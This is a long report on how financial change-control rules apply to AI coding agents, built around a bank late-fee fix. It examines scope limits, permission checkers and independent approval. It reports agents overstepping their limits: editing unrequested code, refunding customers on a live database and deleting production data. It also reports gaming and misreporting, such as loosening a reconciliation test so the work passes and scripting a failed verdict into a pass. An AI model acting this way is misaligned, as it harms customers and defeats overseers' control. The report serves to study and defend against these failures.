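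Article 17 of the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 covers all changes to software, hardware, firmware, systems and security settings. A recital to the regulation explains that changes carry inherent risks "regardless of their scale". A firm can match the amount of testing to the risk, but even a one-line edit needs approval.

Article 17 also requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. A developer who tells an agent to edit the fee function is requesting and implementing the change, even if the agent wrote every line, so someone outside those roles has to approve it.

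Article 16 also requires firms to review source code with static testing, which examines the code without running it, and dynamic testing, which runs it. Firms must analyse and test open-source code before deployment where feasible. The article also applies, in proportion to risk, to systems that people outside the technology department build or manage. This matters more now that a finance analyst can get a working program from a coding agent without a programmer.

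### Card data

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) binds banks and merchants through their contracts with card networks and payment processors, not as a law. It applies to systems that store, process or transmit card data, and to systems that could affect the security of that data. The software vendor CloudApper notes that internal tools such as workforce schedulers can be in scope, depending on how the network connects them.

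The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.5.1* summarises the change-control requirement. Every change to a production component needs a reason and a description, a documented security impact, documented approval from authorised parties, tests showing that security is intact, and a procedure for handling failure. For custom software, the firm must also test each update for protection against common attacks.

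Custom code also needs a review before release. The PCI Security Standards Council allows a manual review, an automated one or a combination. A manual reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the code's author. Management must then approve the release, and the approver can't be the author or the reviewer. A manually reviewed change by a human programmer therefore involves at least three people.

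The standard also requires firms to separate test environments from production and to enforce the separation with access controls. PocketOS, whose agent deleted production data while working in staging, lacked effective separation. Firms must also keep live card numbers out of test environments unless those environments meet the full standard. An agent confined to a test environment without live card numbers cannot leak them.

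### Trading systems

US trading rules contain less about code changes than one might expect, given how fast a faulty trading program can lose money. Regulation SCI, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2014, covers exchanges, clearing agencies, the largest alternative trading systems (private venues that match orders) and a few similar bodies. It does not cover a bank's own trading engine unless the bank runs such a venue.

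Firms under Regulation SCI must have policies for the capacity, integrity and security of their systems, and must keep their development and testing methods current. They do not need the SEC's permission for ordinary software edits, but they report material changes every quarter, using their own written criteria for what is material. A material edit that nobody requested could go unreported because the firm had classed the original ticket as minor.

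The SEC's market access rule is more likely to affect a bank, through its broker-dealer. A broker that sends orders to an exchange must have safeguards that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

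The SEC has used the market access rule to punish a firm for lacking a procedure for changing code, although the rule does not set one out. In 2012 a technician at the broker Knight Capital failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. In its 2013 order, the SEC criticised Knight for having no written procedure that required a second technician to review the deployment.

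The EU's standard on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 or "RTS 6", requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. A designated person must also review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made. Firms must test the algorithm in a separate environment to check that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. They must also have procedures for telling the responsible traders, compliance staff and risk managers about changes to what the system does.

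These duties depend on someone judging whether a change is material or substantial. If nobody has noticed the edit, nobody makes that judgement.

### Where the UK and Singapore differ

The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 when it left the EU, but it has no equivalent of DORA's article on change management. Its operational resilience rules are binding and focus on outcomes. Banks must identify their important business services, set a maximum tolerable disruption for each, and stay within it. Large banks also have a senior manager who is personally accountable for operations and technology. A harmless unrequested edit would not breach any specific provision of the resilience rules, but that manager would find a pattern of such edits hard to explain.

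Singapore divides its rules into binding notices and non-binding guidelines. Under the 2021 technology risk guidelines from its regulator, MAS, firms should assess, test and approve changes before implementing them, and no one person should be able to develop, compile and move code from one environment to another. MAS considers how well a firm follows the guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk. The amendments that Rahmat Lim & Partners describe would add more change management requirements to the binding notices.

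### The regimes side by side

| Regime and force | Trigger | Required approval | Independence | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404, with AS 2201 (US; the Act binds the company, the standard binds the auditor) | Code that could affect published accounts | Whatever the company's own controls require | No fixed rule; auditors accept effective alternatives where staff are few | The auditor tests the controls, not every change |
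| FFIEC booklet (US; guidance) | Systems at an examined bank | No fixed form | Examiners judge it against the risk | Examiners judge it against the risk |
| DORA and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 (EU; binding) | Any change to software, hardware, firmware, systems or security settings | Approval of every change | Approvers separate from those who request and implement | Before use and after maintenance, according to criticality; source code review |
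| PCI DSS (contract) | Production changes to systems that handle card data or could affect its security | Documented approval from authorised parties | A manual reviewer who is not the author, and a manager who is neither | Tests that security is intact, and of custom code against common attacks |
| Regulation SCI (US; binding) | Systems of exchanges, clearing agencies and the largest private venues | None for each change; quarterly reports of material ones | Objective staff or outsiders carry out a yearly review | Firms keep their testing methods current |
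| Market access rule (US; binding) | Brokers' systems for sending orders to a market | None for each change; the chief executive certifies the controls yearly | The broker keeps exclusive control of its safeguards, with limited exceptions | Regular review of whether the safeguards work |
| RTS 6 (EU; binding) | Substantial updates to trading algorithms and material changes to live trading systems | A person designated by senior management | Trading desks separate from risk and compliance | Tests for unintended behaviour, in a separate environment |
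| Operational resilience rules (UK; binding) | Important business services | None for each change | None specific to changes | Tests of whether services stay within tolerable disruption |
| Technology risk guidelines (Singapore; guidance) | Changes to a firm's information assets | Approval before implementation | No individual can develop, compile and move code alone | Before implementation |

A large bank will often fall under several rows. The simplest approach is to build one process that meets the strictest requirement in each column, and many banks do roughly that. The drawback is that a process strict enough for a trading algorithm also slows down changes to an internal web page.

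### The late-fee edits under each rule

Suppose the late-fee bank is listed in the US and operates in the EU, and its fee system is within the scope of PCI DSS. The ticket covered only holiday fees, but the reviewer approved the whole pull request without noticing the three extra edits, and the bank deployed it.

The rounding edit is unauthorised under DORA because the bank never recorded it as a change or assessed it. The reviewer's approval of the whole diff does not authorise it. Article 17 requires firms to specify and plan their changes and document their scope, and this edit was outside the documented scope.

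PCI DSS leads to the same result through different requirements. Nobody stated a reason for the edit, described it or documented its security impact, and nobody with authority over the money function approved it. An assessor might still treat it as a documentation fault in an approved change, since a new rounding rule poses little risk to card data.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the rounding edit breaks no rule directly. It is a lapse in the bank's own change control, and the auditor has to decide how serious that lapse is. The direct effect would probably be small. If the software makes ten million calculations a month to a tenth of a cent, about one in ten will end exactly on a half-cent. Half of those will round differently under the new rule, so the total shifts by half a million cents, or $5,000 a month. (These figures are invented, and calculations with more decimal places would produce fewer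 ties.)

A large bank would not consider $5,000 material. But the auditor must also consider what other errors the same gap could allow, and whether several weaknesses affect the same account, as the new rounding rule and the looser reconciliation test do here.

The test edit is harder to classify because it never runs in production. The PCI DSS change-control requirement covers production components, so the edit is probably outside it. DORA's wording, "all changes to ICT systems", is broad enough to include a test suite, but a bank could dispute that reading.

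The better objection to the test edit is that the European Commission requires testing to be designed to verify that systems "perform as intended", and the edited test no longer verified this. The bank deployed the change after running that test. The edit therefore also undermines the approval of the holiday fix, because the approver relied on a passing result that was weaker evidence than it seemed.

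Many firms give standing approval to routine, low-risk changes, and some include minor library upgrades. If the bank's standing approval covers upgrades to the date library and the required tests ran, the upgrade is authorised even though nobody requested it. Without standing approval, it is unauthorised under both DORA and PCI DSS.

Even if the bank approved the upgrade in advance, it has further duties. If the library is open source, the EU rules require the bank to analyze and test the new version where feasible. Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has also required an inventory of third-party components in custom software. An unnoticed upgrade would leave that inventory out of date, and the bank could then miss a security warning about the version it is actually running.

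If the bank's trading engine also uses the money function, RTS 6 may apply to the rounding edit. A change to how the engine calculates prices or order sizes could well be material, and a reviewer from the cards team would not be the designated reviewer. The US market access rule would matter more if the agent loosened an order-size limit as it loosened the reconciliation test, because that would weaken a safeguard the rule requires.

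The refunds the agent made on the live database are a more direct problem under Sarbanes-Oxley than any of the three edits. The PCAOB defines internal control over financial reporting to include reasonable assurance that a company makes payments only with the authorisation of its management and directors, and nobody at the bank authorised the refunds.

### Whether the rules assume a human author

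None of these regimes exempts machine-written changes. Their duties fall mainly on the firm, and most apply regardless of who or what made the change. CloudApper argues that PCI DSS requirements on code review and secure development apply to all custom software, however the firm produced it. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about audits, though it covers AI in business processes, not coding agents. The accounting firm expects the usual categories of IT general controls to remain relevant but extend to new components such as models, data pipelines and agents.

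CloudApper also presents the opposing view that AI-generated code lacks "author accountability in the traditional sense". The wording of some rules supports this worry. For example, PCI DSS requires manual reviewers to be "individuals other than the originating code author". If the agent counts as the author, the developer who wrote the prompt can be the only reviewer. A manager must still approve the release, but might just confirm that a review took place without reading the code.

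The PCI Security Standards Council accepts automated review in place of manual review, and the clause about other individuals then does not apply. One agent could write the code and another review it, and the only person involved might be the one who signs the change approval.

The standard's purpose supports a stricter reading. The council explains that separating roles helps catch errors and means two people would have to collude to hide something. That protection is much weaker if a developer can direct an agent and also be its only reviewer. Treating the agent's code as written by the developer would restore the protection, but the text does not expressly require this. DORA avoids the problem because it separates the functions of requesting, implementing and approving changes, regardless of who wrote the code.

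AS 2201 is similarly hard to apply to an agent that reviews code, because the auditor must check that "the person performing the control" has the authority and competence to do it. The auditor could instead treat the agent as an automated control, which the PCAOB generally expects to be lower risk if the IT general controls are effective. That expectation is much less convincing for an agent, which may miss an edit it caught the day before, than for a program that applies the same rule every time.

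COSO publishes the internal control framework that most US companies use. According to BDO, COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI separates cases where managers depend on an AI system's output from those where someone re-performs or independently checks the work. A manager who approves a pull request solely because a reviewing agent passed it is depending on that agent. The controls over the agent, including who can change its model or instructions, then become much more important to the audit.

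RTS 6 requires firms to record who made each material change to their trading software and who approved it. If a coding agent made the change, the firm can enter the developer who ran the agent, but the entry won't show whether the developer asked for the change.

The technology-neutral view is clearly stronger on coverage. A bank that deployed an unapproved rounding rule could not excuse itself by saying software wrote it. The gaps are in particular clauses on independence and competence, and a bank can close most of them by stating in its own procedures that whoever instructs an agent counts as the author of its changes.

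A less visible assumption, and one that is harder to fix, is that whoever made a change knows what it contains. Firms usually rely on a description of the change to decide which rules apply, how risky it is and whether it is material. This was never entirely safe, because human programmers also make edits they don't mention, but a developer using an agent may not know the edits were made. If the late-fee bank chose approvers based on the ticket, it would send the change only to the cards team. Using the list of changed files would add the owner of the money function.

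## Stating the limits of a task and checking the result against them

A reviewer identifies unrequested edits by comparing them with the request, but the request may leave its limits unclear. For example, "Stop charging late fees when a payment falls due on a bank holiday" doesn't specify whether the agent may change the shared money function, upgrade a library or refund customers. A bank can fill these gaps by writing down the authorised scope before the agent starts, then comparing everything the agent did with that scope.

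In its control framework of August 2026, AWS recommends stating the limits of a task and checking the result against them. Its main remedy for scope creep is a specification that someone reviews before the agent writes any code. For a bug fix, the specification also lists behaviour that must stay the same.

### Writing the specification

AWS suggests a fixed pattern for requirements, "when [condition], the system shall [behaviour]", because people can test a sentence of that form. A specification for the late-fee task could look like this:

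| Part | Late-fee task |
|---|---|
| Must change | When a payment falls due on a bank holiday, the system shall charge no late fee |
| Must not change | Late fees on all other payments; every other charge, interest amount and refund, to the cent |
| May edit | The file with the fee function, and its test file |
| Protected | The shared money function, the reconciliation tests, library versions, deployment settings, all live data |
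| Stop and ask | The fix needs a file outside the permitted ones; an existing test fails; the holiday calendar is missing |

The new rounding rule breaks the promise to keep other charges the same "to the cent", wherever the agent puts it. Most of the protected list can be permanent, so the bank writes it once for each code repository and grants exceptions in individual tickets. The instruction to stop when an existing test fails matters because the agent may otherwise respond to the failure by loosening the reconciliation test. The bank could also tell the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with written conventions. A sentence with this instruction stopped the rewrites in Xu and Wu's experiment.

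*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a stated scope helps. The study tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each product has an automatic permission checker, a model that approves or blocks the agent's actions. One task was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, but the request did not specify whose. The agent tried to delete another user's files, and the checker approved the deletion.

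Overall, the three checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. However, 132 of the 143 such actions broke rules that were in neither the request nor the agent's tool output, so the checkers had no access to those rules.

Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the permitted environment, owner and software component to each request. When the checkers judged the recorded actions again with this statement, they approved 8–26% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents redid the tasks with the statement, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. These results fit the effect of scope statements that Qu and colleagues found. But Yang and colleagues took their statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete, while a bank's specifications will have gaps.

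Agents may also ignore limits, especially when there are many of them. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 358 coding tasks with about eight written constraints each. Across 14 combinations of model and framework, the agents obeyed an average of 66.6% of the limits on what they could modify. Even the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in a framework called Cline, met every checklist item in only 19.0% of tasks. Newer models may do better, but a bank still has to check the result.

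### The scope check

The check has five steps:

1. List everything the agent touched. Use version control and the logs of commands, installations and database writes, not the agent's own summary.
2. Subtract everything the specification authorised.
3. Take the remaining edits out of the agent's branch, and run the tests as they stood before the agent started, plus any new tests the task called for.
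4. If something fails, put back only the edits that the requested change needs. These are the necessary side edits, and someone should add them to the ticket.
5. Sort the rest. Harmless extras, such as a corrected comment or a leftover draft script, cannot affect the live system or weaken a test. The reviewer can delete them or let them through with a note. Every other edit needs its own ticket.

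In the late-fee example, this gives the following result:

| What the agent touched | Authorised? | Does the holiday fix need it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee function | Yes | Yes | Review as normal |
| New holiday test | Yes | No, but the task allows it | Review as normal |
| Rounding rule | No | No | Own ticket, or discard |
| Reconciliation tolerance | No | No | Own ticket, or discard |
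| Date library | No | No | Own ticket, or discard |

The order of the steps matters because if the reviewer removed only the tolerance edit, the reconciliation test would fail by 60 cents and the looser tolerance would look necessary. Removing the rounding edit as well makes the test pass at its old tolerance. Who may approve the new tickets depends on the bank's segregation of duties.

If the agent had also made refunds on the live database, the check would find them in the database log, and the bank would have to treat them as an incident.

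Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, used a simpler check in nine pieces of their own work, ranging from a Fortran program to books. Each task listed the files an agent could change. After each block of tasks, a coordinating agent compared the project folder with an earlier inventory. It reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Cloud-storage software syncing the folder caused six. Three were edits the coordinating agent made outside any task, mostly at the authors' request. One came from a test command that rebuilt files, and one from a syntax check that an agent ran without being asked.

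These results are weak evidence that the agents stayed in scope, because the coordinating agent was judging its own checks. The rules required it to stop work after every undeclared change, but the check stopped work only four times. The agent once ran a script to change a failed verdict to a pass, which failed only because it edited the wrong line. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes in checks the agent had recorded as clean. A bank should run the comparison in software that the agent cannot edit, and decide in advance to exclude known sources of noise, such as sync files.

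### Unwanted edits inside a permitted file

A check based on file names catches the rounding edit only because the money function is in a separate file. If it were in the same file as the fee function, the list of changed files would show nothing unusual.

A function-level comparison solves this by parsing the old and new code and listing the functions that differ. Diagrams can make such a list easier to understand. Sahni, Zhang and Kaul (2026) found in *Rasoi* that visual maps of changed components helped developers see whether an agent had stayed in scope.

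But a function-level comparison cannot show whether the agent changed too much within the function it had to edit. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 short programs and measured how much code models changed to fix them. In one case, GPT-5.4 fixed a one-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. The late-fee agent could similarly change the minimum fee while adding the holiday rule.

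A behavioural comparison can catch this by running the same inputs through the old and new code and looking for differences that nobody requested. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) describes Testora, a tool that generates the inputs and asks a language model whether each difference fits the pull request's description. Testora found a pull request in SciPy, a scientific software library, that was supposed to add support for more types of array. The developers had merged it without noticing that it also changed the result of an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285.

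These tools still raise many false alarms. When Testora classified a difference as unintended, it was right 58% of the time, and it caught 60% of the unintended differences. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer tool, ORION, which first writes down what each edited function should and should not do differently. In its best run, ORION flagged 49 of 77 faulty pull requests, but also 34 of 77 clean ones. If 50 of a bank's 1,000 pull requests were faulty (an invented figure), ORION would flag about 450 at these rates, and about 32 of those would be faulty. Fu and colleagues sensibly recommend using ORION as an aid that does not block changes.

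The bank can do better with late fees because it knows exactly which results should differ. It can replay a month of past transactions through the old and new versions and require identical results except for late fees on payments due on a holiday. The number of transactions matters because, if amounts run to a tenth of a cent, the old and new rounding rules give different results for only about one amount in 20. A test with 20 random amounts would therefore miss the change 36% of the time.

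Replaying transactions would not reveal the looser reconciliation test, because the test never runs in production. *Assay* (2026) describes a gate that rejects a change if fewer tests ran than before and no person approved the reduction. This would catch a deleted test, but the late-fee agent kept the test and loosened it. Running the old tests on the new code is simpler and would expose the 60-cent gap.

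### Where to enforce the limits

AWS distinguishes deterministic controls, which give the same result every time, from controls that rely on a model's judgement. It puts specifications and AI reviews of scope in the second group. A bank should therefore back up its most important limits with deterministic controls, such as path rules and restricted credentials.

| Where the limit applies | What it stops | What it misses | False alarms and other costs |
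|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or specification | Extra edits that the agent avoids when told to | Limits that the agent forgets or ignores | Blocks nothing, but the agent may ask needless questions or fail the task |
| Tool permissions | Forbidden edits and commands before they happen | Unwanted edits in permitted files; other tools with the same effect | Can block legitimate steps, especially at strict settings |
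| Repository rules | Merges that touch protected paths without the owner's approval | Anything that needs no merge, such as a database command | Legitimate edits to protected paths have to wait |
| Build pipeline | Code that fails the old tests or gives unexpected results | Behaviour that no test covers; anything the agent did before the build | Unreliable tests and intended differences stop good changes |
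| Database and cloud credentials | Actions on live systems that the credential does not allow | Bad code that the bank later deploys itself | Tasks fail when they lack a permission they need |

Tool permissions can fail even when the scope is clear. In Yang and colleagues' tests, some commands to cancel a job contained only its number, so checkers could not identify the job's owner without earlier output. With that output added, the share of out-of-scope cancellations they approved fell from 60% to 4%. Codex's checker also approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run, it approved 16 of 30 such medium-risk actions, usually on the grounds that they were reversible or small. A checker using the same reasoning would approve the rounding edit.

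Restricting one tool also has little effect if an agent can do the same thing with another. In OpenHands, for example, agents could bypass Do and colleagues' narrower editing tools by using the command line.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares written rules with an enforced gate across four coding agents. The gate blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps, and one agent kept trying until the gate had blocked it seven times. In 60 runs with no gate and neutral instructions, agents crossed a boundary four times. The samples were too small to support a conclusion under the study's own criteria.

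Stricter gates can also block legitimate actions. In *Parallax* (2026), a gate on agents' actions blocked none of 50 legitimate actions at its default setting and 18 at its strictest.

Repository rules are more predictable. AWS recommends using branch protection, which prevents anyone from merging code into the main branch without approval, and running agents in an environment that cannot bypass it. Some teams might also cap the size of a change. But in *ANCHOR*, 58 of the 358 reference solutions touched more than four files, so a cap of four files would have flagged about one in six. The rounding edit is short enough to pass any such cap.

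AWS suggests that failures in the build pipeline stop the build on the main branch but only produce warnings on working branches. It cautions that teams will find ways around gates that cause too much friction.

### Credentials limited to the task

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. AWS recommends giving agents their own restricted credentials for outside tools and data, instead of the developer's. The late-fee agent needs to read the code, write to its own branch and use a test database, but it does not need the live database.

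The PocketOS deletion and the copied credentials in the SNARE tests by Qu and colleagues show that the bank must also keep other credentials out of the agent's reach.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which to apply least privilege. A bank can limit which tools the agent sees, when it may use them, which records or amounts it may act on, how much data it gets back, and what access it can pass to other agents. For example, the bank can let an agent read the payments table without giving it access to customers' names.

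Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used 600 invented office tasks to estimate the benefit of setting permissions for each task. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access they would have had with every permission. Adding a small language model that chose permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%. However, that figure includes permissions the model should have granted, and 21% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, above the 10% limit Noyan had set for practical use.

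For recurring tasks, a bank could use trial runs to find the minimum permissions an agent needs. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that removes one permission at a time and reruns the task to see whether the result still passes its tests. The tool was built to find malicious instruction files, and it wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. At $0.22 per file, the method is cheap enough to use on routine maintenance tasks.

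Restricting the agent's credentials would not stop the new rounding rule from taking effect, because once the bank approves and deploys the code, it runs with the fee system's own access to live data.

### Whether tight limits block useful repairs

An agent with tight limits may have to leave a real bug unfixed because it is in the next function. Limits can also lead to worse code. If the agent needs a different rounding rule but may not edit the money function, it might copy the function into the fee file and change the copy, leaving the bank with two versions to maintain.

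The experiments give mixed evidence on whether constraints make agents less likely to complete tasks. In *ANCHOR*, adding constraints raised the share of completed tasks by an average of only 0.7 percentage points, with changes for individual systems ranging from −4.1 to +4.5. But the agents ignored many of the constraints, so this result provides little evidence of how full compliance would affect completion. Zhu, Lim and Kan found that asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut excess editing by about a third and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. However, their tasks were small repairs that never required wider changes.

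Do and colleagues found that stating limits as written rules raised the share of runs that missed the task's objective from 32.1% to 44.0% in smolagents and from 40.1% to 46.9% in OpenHands. Enforcing the limits through permissions lowered it to 29.0% in smolagents and 30.1% in OpenHands. Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash may perform better with written rules.

A limit in the wrong place can make a task impossible, for instance by confining edits to a folder that does not contain the faulty code. Experienced engineers who audited a sample of *ANCHOR*'s constraints judged 6% of them unworkable. The bank therefore needs a quick way to extend the scope when an agent stops and explains which other file it needs.

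Extra repairs can also introduce new faults. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task in the astronomy library Astropy in which a reviewing agent asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. In response, the coding agent added a function and removed an existing variable, though the task required neither change. The resulting code failed the hidden tests, while a smaller fix without these edits passed.

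A reasonable compromise is to have agents report problems outside their task without fixing them. Abdo and Brom did this, and their logs contain 430 such entries. In one book project, agents reported in four tasks that the text never mentioned two of its figures, but nobody acted until the authors noticed the problem themselves. At a bank, someone would have to read these reports and open tickets for the real bugs, or the bugs would stay in the code.

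## Separating duties and approving what the agent wrote

After the scope check, someone independent still has to approve the agent's work before it goes live. Independence was easy to judge when one developer wrote the code and a colleague reviewed it, but it is harder to judge when an agent writes the code from a developer's two-sentence prompt.

### Who the author is

Suppose a product manager at the late-fee bank writes the ticket, a developer assigns it to a coding agent, and the agent opens a pull request from its own account. The code platform lists that account as the author. But the bank can't hold an account responsible for a wrong rounding rule, and the agent acted only because the developer assigned it the ticket.

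Reviewers also consider who is behind an AI-written pull request. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about how they review pull requests. For AI-written ones, 57.5% said the expertise of the person who prompted the agent affects their initial trust, and 32.3% said the tool's reputation does. Unclear ownership would make 29.3% pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code.

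Everyone who instructed the agent on a change should therefore count as an author of that change, and so should anyone who edited the agent's branch by hand. If the agent runs on a schedule and nobody prompts it, the author is whoever wrote its standing instructions.

This rule can disqualify a reviewer partway through a review. On GitHub, a reviewer can ask Copilot for changes by mentioning it in a comment, or can push commits to its branch. A reviewer who writes "Use half-even rounding here" has requested part of the change, so someone else should approve that part. Pointing out a fault is ordinary reviewing, although the line between that and requesting a change is blurry.

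People often give instructions to AI agents in pull request reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied popular public repositories that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Instructions to an AI agent made up 26% of people's review comments on the agent-written ones, but only 1.6% on the human-written ones.

### Four approval arrangements

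| Who approves the agent's code | Are duties separate in form? | Are they separate in substance? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who prompted the agent | Yes, if the agent has its own account | No |
| A second developer | Yes | Yes, if that developer evaluates the diff and has not instructed the agent |
| A second agent | Only if the bank's rules accept an agent as approver | Doubtful, because the agents may share instructions and blind spots |
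| Nobody, because one agent identity edits, merges and deploys | No | No |

A tool that only checks whether the author's account differs from the approver's would let a developer approve a change they prompted the agent to write. The same person would then choose what to ask for and decide whether the result is acceptable, so a dishonest developer could have the agent write a fraudulent edit and then approve it. The developer should still read the diff, and may be the best person to spot edits that nobody asked for, but an independent reviewer has to read it too.

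When a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked its Copilot agent for the work, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that this ensures an independent review before merging. The rule depends on the platform having a record of who assigned the task. If a bank connects its own agent through a general-purpose account, the platform may have no record of who prompted it. The bank would then have to record the developer's name with each pull request and reject that developer's approval.

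**A second developer approves.** Of the four arrangements, this is the closest to what banks did before agents, and the only one that can separate duties in substance without new rules. Whether it does depends on how carefully the second developer reads the diff.

**A second agent approves.** Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have been able to let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a pull request requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default, and new commits cancel an earlier approval. The announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so a bank should check this before turning the feature on.

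Administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. A bank might allow it to approve edits to test files, on the grounds that tests never run in production. In the late-fee example, the looser reconciliation test would then need no human approval.

When one agent identity edits, merges and deploys code, an unrequested edit can reach customers before any person has seen it. Giving each step to a different agent creates separate accounts, but it doesn't separate the duties if one coordinating agent directs them all.

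*Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a similar failure outside software development. At an unnamed technology company, separate agents handled sales, accounting, purchasing and pay. Each agent passed its access review, but together they booked revenue and raised commissions without any person looking at the economics of the whole deal. In 87 cases, the commission exceeded the deal's margin. Acciarri and Sullivan, consultants at the accounting firm PwC, recommend testing segregation of duties across the whole chain of agents. A bank would need to do the same with agents that write, merge and deploy code.

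A bank can also end up with this arrangement by accident, through the automated workflows that run its tests and deployments. GitHub treats Copilot as an outside contributor, so by default these workflows do not run on its code until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this step to give developers test results sooner. But workflows can have access to passwords and tokens. If an agent can edit a deployment workflow that runs without approval, it may be able to deploy its own code. A bank that wants faster tests should keep deployment credentials out of any workflow that an agent can start.

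### How well AI reviewers catch mistakes

AI reviewers catch many faults, but they also approve a lot of wrong code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. The models could read the whole repository and run their own tests. They reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

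| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes. The true figure may be lower, because the stricter tests sometimes checked for things the task didn't require. This may have happened with 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong.

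The experiment measured whether reviewers caught wrong code, not whether they caught unrequested code. Shen and colleagues told the reviewers to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, so a reviewer could correctly accept a tidy refactoring that nobody had asked for. To catch unrequested code, a bank would have to give its reviewing agent the specification and tell it to reject anything outside the authorised scope.

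Reviewing agents can also miss the same bugs as the agents they check. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found textbook bugs, such as an off-by-one error, in every run. When spotting the bug required knowledge of the business, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the function. In one function the bug was the choice of interpolation method, and in all five runs the reviewer flagged the sorting but accepted the method as correct. Results also varied between model families, so a reviewing model from another company might catch some bugs that the coding agent's model misses. But no model can learn from its training which rounding rule a particular bank has chosen.

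If both agents read the same outdated instruction file, the line that leads the coding agent to change the rounding rule also gives the reviewing agent a reason to approve the change. The bank should keep the reviewer's instructions somewhere that neither the developer nor the coding agent can edit.

A reviewing agent also needs read-only access, or it can become an author of the code it reviews. Wynter found that Fable 5.1 edited pull requests that were already correct and, in five of 25 runs, deleted the new feature. If such an agent could also approve pull requests, it would be approving its own unrequested changes.

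Using AI reviews as advice to a human reviewer avoids the independence problem, but the benefits are uncertain. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to different parts of the code. The experts found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 45% of agents' pull requests were merged when only AI tools had reviewed them, compared with 68% when only people had. The study attributes part of the gap to noisy AI comments. People may also choose to review pull requests they already want.

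On this evidence, a bank should treat a reviewing agent as a cheap extra test and still require a second person to approve the change.

### Whether scope creep breaks the approval chain

Even with a second person, there is an argument that unrequested edits undermine approval:

1. An approval covers only what the approver understood.
2. Approvers often fail to notice an agent's extra edits.
3. Therefore, approved code contains changes that nobody approved.

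**An approval covers only what the approver understood.** The bank requires approval so that someone will assess a change before it affects customers, and approving an edit without reading it does not achieve this. People are still bound by contracts they sign without reading, which is a good reason to hold the reviewer responsible for the whole diff, including the parts they did not read.

The argument needs only a weaker premise, that an approval covers the edits the approver knew about and had reasonable grounds to accept. This answers a better objection, which is that requiring complete understanding is too strict. Nobody who approves an upgrade to a date library has understood every line of it, and by that standard most human-written changes would also have gone live unapproved. A reviewer can meet the weaker standard for a library upgrade by seeing it in the diff, checking the release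 notes and relying on tests, but a reviewer who never saw the new rounding rule has not met it.

Reviewers differ in what they consider reasonable grounds. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what most often convinces them that they have checked a pull request enough to approve it. For AI-written code, 55.2% said being able to reason through all the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Another 23.8% relied on tests that cover the risky behaviour, and 8.8% on an explanation from the prompter or the pull request's description. The late-fee change would probably satisfy the last two groups, because its tests pass and its description might mention only the holiday rule.

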